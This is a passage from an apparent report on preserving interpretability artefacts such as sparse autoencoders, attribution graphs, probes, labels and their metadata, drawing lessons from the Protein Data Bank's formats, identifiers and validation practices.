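Because retraining doesn't recover a lost SAE, an archive should keep the files for any SAE or transcoder that a published claim relies on. People also build new tools with these files. THU-KEG, for instance, used the SAEs that Google had released for Gemma 3 27B to fine-tune that model into *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, which writes labels for latents directly from their decoder directions.

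An SAE of ordinary size takes up only 0.35 gigabytes, so a registry has little reason to be strict about which ones it accepts. But developers often train dozens of variants, with different numbers of latents and levels of sparsity, and only one or two end up in the paper. Depositing those, plus a list of the settings for the others, would be enough in most cases. Cross-layer transcoders need more thought, since one could take as much space as a thousand ordinary SAEs.

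### Labels and example texts

Most people navigate an SAE using its labels and the passages on which each latent is most active, which can take up more space than the SAE itself. In March 2025 Neuronpedia, the free website for browsing latents, published all its public data. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports a total of over 4 terabytes for more than 60 million latents. That is roughly 67 kilobytes per latent, or 1.1 gigabytes for an SAE with 16,384 latents, about three times the size of the SAE in the table. The ratio varies with the file format and the number of examples kept. At the time, Neuronpedia kept an average of about 50 recorded activations per latent.

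Anyone with the SAE can generate new labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open pipeline in which language models write the labels, and five new ways to score them. But the new labels won't be the same as the old ones. Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for Gemma 2 latents after designing a new prompt for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When its staff labelled a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code, the existing prompts produced descriptions like "snippets of code" for everything. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that a prompt written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the example code, because comments and variable names that the model had never seen made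 the top examples impossible to interpret.

An archive should keep old labels when new ones arrive, along with the date, the model that wrote them and the text it was given. Otherwise a paper from 2024 may refer to a latent by a name that no longer exists. Labels written by people deserve particular care because no pipeline can regenerate them. Neuronpedia began with a game in which players explained neurons, and it collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

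Saving space is easier with example texts. GLUScope's dataset identifies each example by its position in a public set of texts, so it doesn't need to store another copy of the passage. This works as long as the public set stays available and unchanged.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so the file is small compared with the transcoders it refers to. The people most likely to reuse it want to check a published explanation or compare many graphs. For example, Michael Kenney's tool circuit-motifs takes any graph in Neuronpedia's format and searches it for small, recurring patterns of connections, a method he borrowed from systems biology.

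If the model and the transcoders are public, anyone can regenerate an attribution graph from the prompt and the settings. Neuronpedia also displays the graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. Outsiders can't regenerate those, and if the files disappeared, only the pictures and descriptions in the paper would remain.

Newer graphs depend on more than transcoders. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added attention nodes to graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. These nodes come from a second kind of sparse network, Lorsa, so a deposit of such a graph has to identify both the transcoders and the Lorsa networks.

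### Probes, steering vectors and lenses

Probes and steering vectors are only 11 kilobytes each, so a registry could store them inside the record itself. The examples a researcher used to make them are more important to keep. With the two sets of prompts, anyone can recompute a steering vector in minutes and judge whether the prompts differed in some unintended way, which they couldn't tell from the vector alone.

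Other small tools fitted to a single model, such as Jacobian lenses, belong in this group. A Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model's activations represent at each token. In July 2026 Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models and asked volunteers to contribute more, especially for larger models.

### Natural-language readings

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two language models to turn an activation into ordinary English. The verbaliser writes a description of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description, which measures how much information the text preserved. Anthropic trained NLAs for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia made them available to everyone.

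The readings are short, about three paragraphs per token in these two cases, but the models that produce them can be very large. If a verbaliser and a reconstructor were each as big as Gemma 3 27B, the pair would take 108 gigabytes. Andy Xu trained a smaller pair for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia's staff found it workable for simple concepts, but couldn't use it to reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning a line of poetry.

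NLAs sometimes confabulate, producing fluent descriptions that are wrong. An archive should keep the readings that a paper quotes and at least link to the exact pair of models behind them. With that pair and the activation, a sceptic can generate several more readings and check whether they agree. Storing readings in bulk is of little use, because they are easy to produce and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell the good ones from the bad.

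### Written findings about one model version

The result about the word "again" concerns neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B-0424. The first number is the layer, counted from zero, so 31 is the last of 32. The finding takes a few hundred bytes to write down and applies only to that version of OLMo, because neuron 9634 of the last layer may do something else in another version. Biecek and colleagues want this kind of result in a shared repository. People about to study or deploy the same model would use it most.

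Reproducing a finding used to take weeks of expert work. Lin and colleagues think that starting an interpretability project now often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt to an AI model, and that the results are hard to find afterwards. They describe Zach Goldfine's framework for having AI agents repeat published experiments on other models. His first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. If repeating an experiment becomes this cheap, there is less reason to preserve every intermediate file. A record of the outcome is still useful, particularly when the replication failed, so the next team knows what to expect.

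### What to keep and what to replace with a recipe

Given these figures, an archive can store SAEs, labels, graphs, probes, vectors and findings, link to weights and checkpoints that others already store, and ask for a recipe and a small sample instead of full activations. A typical deposit for a model like Gemma 3 27B might contain one SAE at four bytes per number, its labels and examples, and a few graphs, and take up about 2 gigabytes. Ten thousand such deposits would take up 20 terabytes, which is less than the activations for two billion tokens at one hook point.

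Outsiders can't regenerate activations from closed models or graphs from unreleased transcoders, so the archive should make an exception and accept the files themselves where the developer allows it.

### Gemma Scope 2 as a test case

Google made a similar choice about what to publish in Gemma Scope 2, which is, as far as its developers know, the largest release of interpretability tools by an AI company. It covers the pretrained and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, ten models in total.

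For every layer of every model, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. They also trained transcoders for each MLP, with and without an extra linear connection from input to output. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists two standard sizes, 16,000 and 262,000 latents, each at two levels of sparsity. That makes 20 networks per layer, or 1,240 for one version of the 27-billion-weight model. The first Gemma Scope covered much less of its 27B model. Google's *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, the set of residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 27B, has folders for only three layers.

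Four layers of each model received a wider range, including SAEs with about a million latents. For one combination of settings, the team also trained extra copies from different random starting points, which let outsiders measure how many features change between training runs. The release includes crosscoders that read the same four layers together. Only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights, have cross-layer transcoders.

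McDougall and colleagues' figure of over a trillion trained parameters for the whole release seems low. If the published list of networks is complete, the every-layer SAEs and transcoders for the two versions of the 27-billion-weight model alone have about 3.5 trillion parameters, or 14 terabytes at four bytes each. The 110 petabytes of stored data are about 165 times the 667 terabytes calculated above, which is plausible for activations saved from ten models, at several hook points per layer, over more than a billion tokens.

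The release consists of the trained networks, evaluations and software, but not the activations or the text behind most of them. That text came from the mixture Google used to pretrain Gemma 3, which it has not published. Outsiders can therefore compute activations on their own text, but they can't repeat the original training runs, so it is especially important to preserve copies of the SAEs for the pretrained models. Those for the chat models are easier to approximate, because the team took users' questions from two public collections and had the Gemma models write the answers.

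Google DeepMind had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority before the release, but it hoped the tools would be useful to others. David Chanin, who develops the SAELens software library, made the SAEs on Neuronpedia for the newer Gemma 4 models.

### The Hugging Face Hub

Most of these files are on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can upload models and datasets. Huang (2026) counts more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications there in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, which announced that the chip company had agreed to buy the site's owner. The Hub hosts Gemma Scope 2 and GLUScope's data. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* directs readers to the Hub for its two SAEs, one for layer 50 of the larger model and one for layer 19 of the smaller.

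The Hub is very good at storing and delivering large files, but it is less useful for finding out what interpretability artefacts exist, because it files an SAE as a model. Gemma Scope 2 has more than a thousand networks for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, all in one repository, which the Hub counts as one model. To find a particular SAE, a user has to know how the folders are organised. In Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one set of folders has many variants for four layers, another has fewer variants for every layer, and each SAE has a small configuration file that gives its exact sparsity.

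Descriptions on the Hub are free text, and mistakes get through. That repository is for the chat version of the 4-billion-weight model, but its description says the SAEs in an example folder were trained on the pretrained 270-million-weight model. Someone probably copied the text from another repository. A PDB biocurator would probably catch an error like this, but the Hub has nobody in that job.

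### Neuronpedia and its Explorer

Neuronpedia specialises in letting users look inside the artefacts, which the Hub does not offer. Its March 2025 export covered 11 models. By late 2026 its home page listed 40, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and over 5 terabytes of data. Neuronpedia says it added more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2 that January, more than the whole export had contained. The home page lists 50 million searchable latents, fewer than either the export or the January addition, so that figure is presumably out of date or covers only part of the collection.

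Neuronpedia has also moved beyond SAEs and now includes over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models and 8.6 million MLP neurons from ten. The site added the neurons in November 2026, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. It had started in 2023 as a guide to the neurons of GPT-2, so this was a return to its original subject.

Neuronpedia's weak point as an archive is that much of its material is easier to browse than to download. Its *API and Exports* page offers complete downloads for some SAEs, and users can request the rest by email, usually getting a reply within 48 hours. Neuronpedia often relies on the Hub to store the SAE files themselves. Its record for the Gemma 2 9B SAE links to the file in Google's Hub repository, and Neuronpedia keeps 35 models of its own in a Hub account. A long Hub outage would leave many Neuronpedia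 entries without a public copy of the SAE they describe.

In April 2026 Neuronpedia also opened the Interpretability Explorer, a map of papers, tools, replications, datasets and tutorials that anyone can add to. It is the nearest thing the field has to a general index. Lin and colleagues created it because people kept asking what the latest tools were and whether anyone had replicated a given paper. It was still marked as beta in late November. It groups entries by topic, which suits someone new to circuit tracing better than someone who has just downloaded a model and wants every known artefact and finding for that exact version.

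### Collections of model weights

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which runs the PDB's European data centre, has started *BioAIrepo*, a small pilot archive for AI models in biology, inside an existing database called BioStudies. It stores weights, descriptions and other files, and links to the datasets that developers used to build and test each model. The institute chose the first models, which cover microscopy, gene splicing, protein structure and large-scale molecular data, and is still working on a simpler way for others to submit theirs.

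BioAIrepo was inspired by "model zoos", curated collections for one field, such as BioImage.IO for microscopy and Kipoi for genomics. It lists no interpretability artefacts, but it is a useful precedent because an institute with long experience of public archives chose to store models in a database it already had.

Weightpedia has pages about single weights. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim pick weights at random from the OpenAI model trained on Python, most of whose weights are zero. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples, and try to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. So far they have published initial visualisations and a few case studies.

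### What happened to earlier sites

OpenAI Microscope opened in 2020 as a collection of images showing what every significant neuron in eight vision models responds to. OpenAI's announcement is still online, but it is unclear whether the site it links to still works. A registry could at least have recorded whether the site works and where any surviving copy is kept.

In 2022 Neel Nanda made Neuroscope, which showed the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in a range of language models. It inspired GLUScope, and in February 2026 Gerstner and Schütze still described Neuroscope as a working resource, but one that nobody had updated for newer models. Neuronpedia used Nanda's data when it started in 2023, so at least some of the collection has existed in more than one place.

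## Formats, identifiers and metadata

An SAE file contains two matrices and two lists of constants, and the model it belongs to can't be identified from these numbers. To use the file, a researcher needs to know the exact model version, the hook point, the scaling of the activations, the tokeniser, the training text and the numerical precision. Getting one of these wrong seldom causes an error message. The SAELens documentation says that its SAEs accept "any activation tensor of the right shape" (a tensor is a block of numbers with any number of dimensions), and its example feeds random numbers into an SAE for Gemma 2.

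### Plausible results from the wrong input

Many people who train SAEs first multiply the activations by a constant, so that their average length has a standard value. Take the small SAE from the first section, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 4.5, and suppose its creator halved every activation before training. The activation (6, 8) should be entered as (3, 4), which activates only the third latent, at 5. A user who doesn't know about the halving enters (6, 8). The scores are then 6, 8 and 10, so all three latents are active, and the user concludes that the model is representing three concepts instead of one. The reconstruction, (12, 16), is twice the input, but a user who reads only the labels has no reason to look at it.

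Hook points are easy to confuse. The Hub page *SAE: openai-community/gpt2 layer 6* gives the model, the layer, the training text and the number of latents, but not where in layer 6 the activations came from. In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream before and after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output all have 768 numbers per token, so the SAE would accept any of them.

Even a careful description of which activations an SAE takes as input can mislead. dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* explains that layers count from zero and that the output of layer L is entry L + 1 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states, because entry 0 holds the embeddings. This works for layers 7, 15 and 23. It probably fails for layer 31, the last one, because Hugging Face's code normally applies the model's final normalisation before it stores the last entry. The SAE was trained on activations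 taken directly from the layer, without that step. Anyone who copied the page's example for layer 31 would then be using rescaled activations, although their width, 4,096, would still be correct. The depositor ran 256 real activations through this SAE and got finite reconstructions, but that test would pass with or without the normalisation.

A model's activations also depend on the software that loads it. TransformerLens used to change a model's weights on loading. For a model like GPT-2, it merged each normalisation step's learned scale into the next weights and shifted the weights that write to the residual stream so that their average was zero. This changed the model's activations but not its predictions. Version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. According to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, users can also keep the old hook names without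 the old processing, so a hook name alone no longer shows which activations an SAE expects.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a similar problem in Hugging Face's Transformers library. From version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tensor instead of a tuple (a short list) whose first item was that tensor, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written for the earlier version typically took the first item. When applied to a tensor, the same code selects the first prompt in the batch, so an experiment on 32 prompts may have changed only one of them.

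Numerical precision usually matters less, with some exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, and TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that this greatly amplifies small errors. In the OLMo deposit, the model ran in bfloat16, the saved activations are in float16, and the example code loads the SAE in float32. Float16 can't represent values above 65,504, which bfloat16 can, so if a model has a few enormous activations, saving them in float16 could lose them.

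The tokeniser and the training text matter most for chat models. A base model and its chat version may split ordinary words identically but use different markers between turns. If an SAE was trained only on web pages, its training data contained few of these markers.

### Safetensors and GGUF

Most new SAEs and models on the Hub use safetensors, a file format for tensors. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is JSON text of at most 100 megabytes and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The raw numbers follow. For an OLMo SAE with 163,840 latents, the header might list the encoder matrix as 4,096 by 163,840 in float32, stored in the first 2,684,354,560 bytes after the header. A program can then read that matrix without loading the other tensors.

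The older way to save tensors is pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can run any code on the computer that opens the file. The safetensors format avoids this risk by storing only the tensors' numbers and a description of them.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format and transferred it in April 2026 to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark, repository and governance, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the day-to-day work. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face therefore shouldn't give Nvidia ownership of the format. A registry could reasonably require safetensors for every deposit of weights, but it would still need to record the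 hook point and the normalisation elsewhere.

GGUF, a format from the llama.cpp project for running models on ordinary computers, usually stores the weights, the tokeniser and settings such as the number of layers in one file, so the tokeniser can't get separated from its model. However, people mostly use GGUF for quantised models, in which each weight has been rounded to a few bits, and this changes the activations. So a registry should give a quantised file its own record, with the original model as its parent.

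### SAELens settings and hook names

SAELens comes closest to providing a standard description of an SAE. It saves each SAE as a safetensors file with a small configuration file. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* lists the main settings, including the model name, hook name, dataset, context size, input width, number of latents, normalisation and precision. These cover most of what is missing from the GPT-2 page.

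Three gaps remain. The model's name is a short string such as "gpt2-small", without a hash to show which copy of the weights the trainer used. The architecture in the saved file can differ from the one used in training, because SAELens saves batch top-k SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs so that they work on batches of any size. The settings also change between versions. SAELens version 6 renamed some and removed many others, including a separate field for the layer, which duplicated the hook name. A registry that copied these files would need to record the SAELens version with each one.

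The names of hook points vary more. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* gives two names for most places, an older one that is the same for every architecture and a newer one that follows each model's own structure. NNsight, another popular library, runs Hugging Face's original code and inherits its names, so the layers are at one address in GPT-2 and another in Llama. Dumas wrote nnterp to put uniform names on top of NNsight. All the entries below refer to the residual stream after the sixth layer, number 5 when counting from zero:

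| Software | Name |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens, older style | blocks.5.hook_resid_post |
| TransformerLens, version 3 style | blocks.5.hook_out |
| Hugging Face and NNsight, GPT-2 | transformer.h.5 (its output) |
| Hugging Face and NNsight, Llama | model.layers.5 (its output) |
| Hugging Face's list of hidden states | hidden_states[6] |
| nnterp | layers_output[5] |

In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which has 34 standard hook points for architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including models with several residual streams. Lin describes a viewer that shows where each point is in a given model, how the model computes the values there, and how two architectures differ. This is more useful to a registry than a list of names, because each name needs a definition. The documentation for candle-mi, a Rust library, shows the level of detail required. It reuses the older TransformerLens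 names and specifies the shape of each tensor. For attention queries, it also states that the values are those before RoPE, a step that encodes each token's position.

A registry could adopt the 34 points as its vocabulary and keep a table of equivalent names in other software. The risk is that one small organisation, Neuronpedia, controls the list, which was only a few months old at the end of 2026. The registry should keep a dated copy of the definitions so that old records stay readable if the list changes.

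### General metadata schemes

Several communities have developed schemes for describing models and datasets. None of the main schemes covers model internals, but a registry could borrow from each.

| Scheme | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | A model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations, mostly in prose | Hook points, and a fixed structure that software can check |
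| Croissant | The files in a dataset, their hashes and the meaning of each column | The model and hook point behind a set of activations |
| FAIR4ML | A machine-learning model, including its task, training data and the model it was fine-tuned from | Anything inside the model, such as layers or latents |
| DOME | The data, optimisation, model and evaluation behind supervised machine learning in biology | Unsupervised tools such as SAEs |
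| FAIR principles | General aims: data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable | Any specific fields |

Model cards are the most common of these formats, but Biecek and colleagues object that they are static and can't keep up as people learn more about a model. This is a good reason to give findings their own records instead of adding them to the card. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, suits the training text and any saved activations. FAIR4ML has the best general fields for describing the model itself. Both build on schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines read, so a registry could combine them and add its own terms for hook points, normalisation and weight processing.

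DOME suits probes better than SAEs. It includes a question about how researchers separated training examples from test examples, which a reader needs to know about a probe. An SAE has no correct answers to test against, so many of the questions don't apply.

The FAIR principles are too general to specify which fields a depositor should fill in. They do include the rule that metadata should remain available after the data are gone, but few model hubs follow it.

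### Identifiers

SAELens finds an SAE on the Hub by its repository name and a path within the repository. These are not enough for a citation, because the owner can upload different weights to the same place, rename the repository or delete it. Two people who follow the same paper's instructions a year apart may download different files without noticing. The Hub keeps a history, so a user can request a particular revision by its commit hash, a code that identifies a saved state of the repository. Papers would be much easier to reproduce if authors quoted this hash, though it only helps while the repository exists.

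A content hash is a short code calculated from a file's bytes, and it works without the Hub. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different code. Anyone can therefore check that a copy is the right one, wherever it came from. But the same model has different hashes in bfloat16, float32 and GGUF, and a large model consists of several files, so a record needs to list all the hashes and note which versions were converted from which.

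A hash doesn't show where to find the file. A digital object identifier (DOI) does, because the organisation that issues it commits to keeping it linked to a page about the item. But the DOI doesn't guarantee that the file behind the page is unchanged, so a registry needs a DOI for the record and hashes for the files.

Records also need version numbers, and the PDB has a workable rule for assigning them, described by Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026) in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. A change to the coordinates, the sequence or the chemical description creates a new major version, and any other change creates a minor one. The entry keeps its accession code, and a separate archive, started in 2017, holds the latest file for every major version. For an SAE, new weights would be a major change. Correcting the normalisation field should also count as one, because people who relied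 on the old value got different results.

The PDB also shows why identifiers should start out long. It expects to use up its four-character codes by 2028, so it is moving to twelve characters, such as pdb_00001abc for the old 1ABC. The fixed prefix lets software pick out PDB entries in published papers, and a similar prefix would help a registry count how often people cite its records.

### Lineage and inherited findings

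Biecek and colleagues count more than 180,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Nobody will study all of them, so the registry's designers have to decide what to show a user who looks up an unexamined model.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz et al., 2025) proposes a graph in which each node is a model in a particular state and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning. Each arrow is labelled with details of the change, including the data and settings used. If a path leads from one model to another, the second descends from the first and implicitly inherits its training data. A developer who has to withdraw a dataset, for example, can use the graph to find the models it affected.

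The Hub already has a simple version of this, called a model tree. On the OLMo page, the tree lists Olmo-3-1025-7B as the base model, but the SAEs are for its descendant, Olmo-3-7B-Think. The tree may be correct about ancestry, but a user who relied on it to choose a model for the SAEs would load the wrong one. A registry should therefore use separate arrows for "fine-tuned from" and "trained on the activations of".

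Training data pass down the graph automatically, but findings may not. If fine-tuning changed only layers 20 and above, every activation before layer 20 is identical on the same prompt, and a finding about those activations alone carries over exactly. If it changed all the layers, even a small shift in the activations can affect a finding. In the small SAE above, the activation (3, 4) gives the third latent a score of 5. If fine-tuning changes that activation to (2.6, 3.6), the score drops to 4.44, just below the threshold, and the latent switches off.

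Experiments suggest that SAEs trained on a base model often work on its chat version, but not reliably. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on base models and ran them on the chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed activations well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose chat weights differed unusually widely from its base weights. Even when reconstruction is good, the chat model's later layers can use a latent differently while it stays active on the same passages.

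A registry shouldn't present findings about a parent model as facts about its descendants. It could list them as "found in the parent, untested here" and update the entry when someone tests them. To test an SAE, a researcher could run a few thousand tokens through the descendant and compare the SAE's reconstruction error with its error on the parent, which is a small job for a model of ordinary size. To test the neuron that pushes OLMo towards the word "again", a researcher could first compare its output weights in the two models, then check whether it still activates in the same contexts.

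### An example record

The record below describes dams2005's recommended SAE for layer 15. The identifier is invented. Where the Hub description lacks a value, the entry lists what the depositor would need to supply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | sae_00000001, version 1.0 |
| Type | Top-k SAE, k = 64, with tied encoder and decoder |
| Creator | dams2005 |
| Model | allenai/Olmo-3-7B-Think |
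| Model revision | To supply: commit hash, and SHA-256 of each weight file |
| Model's ancestor | allenai/Olmo-3-1025-7B |
| Hook point | Residual stream after layer 15, counting from zero |
| Name in the software used | Output of model.layers[15] in Hugging Face Transformers |
| Weight processing | None |
| Normalisation | None |
| Input width and latents | 4,096 and 163,840 |
| Tokeniser | To supply: name and revision |
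| Preparation of the text | End-of-text separators inserted, padding removed, chunks of up to 8,192 tokens |
| Training text | Dolma v1_6-sample and Dolci-Instruct-SFT, about 20 million tokens (to supply: revisions) |
| Precision | Model in bfloat16, saved activations in float16, SAE loaded in float32 |
| Files | sae_weights.safetensors and cfg.json (to supply: address and SHA-256 of each) |
| Software | olmo-sae-builder and SAELens (to supply: versions, including Transformers) |
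| Reported error | Normalised mean squared error of 0.303 at the end of training |
| Labels | None |
| Test sample | To supply: 1,000 tokens with their activations and active latents |
| Licence | To supply |

This deposit is better documented than most, and the missing entries are mainly hashes and version numbers. Software could fill in nearly all of them automatically when the SAE is saved.

The test sample is probably the most valuable field, because it helps users locate mistakes as well as detect them. If a user's activations for the same tokens differ from the depositor's, the mistake is in the model, the tokeniser, the hook point or the loading software. If only the latents differ, the mistake is in the SAE's settings. A sample for layer 31 would have exposed the suspected problem with that layer's example code, even though the written description looked complete.

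The registry shouldn't require every field. It could reject deposits that lack a model revision, hook point, normalisation entry or file hash, and accept deposits missing other fields as incomplete. Transcoders would need two hook points, one for the input and one for the output, and crosscoders would need a list.

### How the PDB replaced its file format

The PDB's first format copied the layout of an 80-column punched card. Each line described one atom, and each item had a fixed position on the line. Atom numbers had five columns, so a file could hold at most 99,999 atoms. The label for a chain, one of the long molecules in a structure, had a single column, so a file could label at most 62 chains using the 26 capital letters, 26 lowercase letters and ten digits.

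By the mid-1990s some new structures, such as parts of the ribosome, did not fit in a single file. *Announcing mandatory submission of PDBx/mmCIF format files for crystallographic depositions* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) says that the archive split them into several entries with separate accession codes, which made the data very hard to use. The limit became impossible to ignore with two structures of the entire HIV-1 capsid, the protein shell around the virus's genetic material. *PDBx/mmCIF Ecosystem* (Westbrook, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that the capsid would have needed 25 files.

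The mmCIF format was already available as a replacement. It labels every value by name instead of by position, and a separate dictionary defines each name, its type, permitted values and links to other items. A program can check a file against the dictionary, and the dictionary can grow without making old files unreadable. By 2019 the dictionary had more than 4,300 items. Curators, software developers and other users can request changes, and the wwPDB usually updates it once or twice a month.

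| Year | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Work begins on a format for large molecules | IUCr working group |
| 1997 | Approval of the mmCIF dictionary | IUCr's committee for the CIF standard |
| 2011 | Agreement to support mmCIF in all crystallographic software | Leading developers and senior wwPDB staff |
| 2012 | Freeze on the old format | wwPDB |
| 2014 | mmCIF becomes the archive's master format | wwPDB, with its mmCIF Working Group |
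| 2019 | mmCIF compulsory for new crystal structures | wwPDB |
| 2027 (planned) | No old-format files for new entries | wwPDB |

Adams and colleagues date the change of master format to 2007, but Westbrook and colleagues and the wwPDB date it to 2014. The archive has distributed mmCIF files since the late 1990s, and RCSB PDB has set 21 July 2027 as the date when new entries will stop getting files in the old PDB format. By then the two formats will have run side by side for about thirty years. Earlier entries will keep their PDB-format files where possible.

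Software was the slowest part of the change to mmCIF. Scientists used dozens of programs that read the old format, and in 2022 all but about 2,650 of some 188,000 structures still fitted it, although Westbrook and colleagues point out that the exceptions were among the most interesting. The old files were also easy to read and edit by hand, and *PDB-tools web* (2020) still described the format as popular. According to Berman and colleagues, mmCIF had been available for about fifteen years before the main developers agreed to use it in their programs. The wwPDB could then make it compulsory without much disruption, because the three software systems behind more than 90% of crystallographic deposits could all write mmCIF.

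A registry for interpretability artefacts could avoid much of that delay by starting with named fields and an expandable dictionary, and by involving software developers before announcing any rules. Far fewer programs are involved. SAELens already writes most of the necessary fields and can load SAEs from other libraries through converters. Adding hashes and a test sample to its save function would probably produce more complete records than any instructions to depositors would.

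## Checking the quality of a deposit

A complete record can still describe a poor SAE. Structural biologists have the same problem with tidy files that contain wrong structures, so the PDB publishes a validation report with standard quality measures for each entry. A registry could do this for SAEs with little extra work. But the usual SAE scores are much weaker evidence of quality than the measures crystallographers rely on, because an SAE whose weights have barely changed from their random starting values can score almost as well as a fully trained one.

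### The PDB's validation report

For a crystal structure, the report covers the measurements, the fit between the model and the measurements, and the model's chemistry. The checks on the measurements look for problems such as missing spots, or a crystal that was really two crystals grown together. The main measure of fit is the R-factor:

R = (sum of |F_obs − F_calc|) / (sum of F_obs)

F_obs is the measured size of a structure factor, F_calc is the size calculated from the model, and the sums run over all the structure factors. If three measured values are 100, 50 and 50, and the model gives 90, 60 and 50, then R is 20/200, or 10%.

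Crystallographers can lower R by adding adjustable parts to the model, whether or not those parts are real. So they set aside a small share of the measurements before fitting, and calculate R on that share alone, which gives a value called R-free. Terwilliger and Bricogne point out that before R-free came into use in the 1990s, a model could fit the noise in its data to an unknown degree, and nobody could assess this later if the authors hadn't deposited the data.

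The chemistry checks need only the coordinates. Chemists know the normal lengths and angles of bonds, how close two atoms can come and which twists of a protein's backbone are plausible, so software can flag the exceptions.

The report ranks a structure's main scores against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution (the fineness of detail in the data). It also flags individual parts of the molecule, since a structure with good overall scores may still be wrong at the one site where a drug binds. Terwilliger and Bricogne say that a thorough inspection would find at least some incorrect features in most crystal structures. They add that better tools typically reveal further errors in old entries, so an entry that has passed validation may later turn out to contain errors.

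### An honest error and a fabrication

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial transport protein, and later published structures of related proteins. Five years after the first paper, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a similar protein, which looked very different. Chang traced the discrepancy to a program written in his laboratory, which had reversed the sign of certain differences between measurements. The error inverted the electron density map, and his group had fitted a plausible but wrong model to it, so he retracted five papers.

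The mistake did not show in the fit scores. Chang's group had fitted several copies of the model at once, and explained in the retraction that this gave reasonable values even for wrong structures. But the original measurements were sound, so the group could recalculate the structures from them.

In 2006, a group at the University of Alabama at Birmingham published a structure of C3b, an immune system protein, in *Nature*. Bert Janssen and three colleagues examined the group's deposited files and found two problems. Protein crystals contain a lot of disordered water, which affects some diffraction spots in a characteristic way, but the deposited structure factors showed no sign of this effect. The model also had gaps between layers of molecules, with nothing to hold the crystal together. In 2009, the university concluded that a former researcher had probably fabricated this structure and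 ten others.

The gaps were visible in the coordinates alone, but the missing water could be detected only from the structure factors, which the authors had deposited before the PDB required them. In both cases, scientists with a competing structure found the problem after publication.

### Validation before peer review

In 2011 a task force set up by the PDB recommended that authors send journals a validation report with any paper on a crystal structure. Many authors couldn't do this because they deposited their structures too late. Joosten and colleagues argued in 2013 that authors should deposit before or when they submit, because referees need the report to judge whether the data support the paper's claims. A deposit made a few days before acceptance satisfies the journal's rule but comes too late to help the referees.

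The main argument for waiting was authors' fear that a deposit would prompt rivals to rush out their own papers. Joosten and colleagues had experienced this themselves and thought the fear legitimate. Depositors could already hide the protein's sequence, and the paper suggested letting them hide the entry's title too.

The wwPDB strongly agreed in its *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2013). Its leaders said they had written to the main journals in 2010, asking them to require reports with manuscripts. *Acta Crystallographica Section D* began requiring them that year, and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* followed in 2012. The wwPDB's leaders also promised that the deposition software due in 2014 would include an option to hide titles.

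Interpretability researchers compete with one another, so a registry should be able to issue a private quality report that authors can send to reviewers while the deposit is still on hold.

### A basic report for an SAE

The first number in such a report would be the average number of active latents per token, usually called L0. The second would be the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

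As before, x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, while x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always outputs x̄ scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Some software divides by the average of ‖x‖² instead, which gives a smaller error whenever the average activation is far from zero. The OLMo deposit in the previous section reports a normalised error of 0.303, and readers need to know which version that is.

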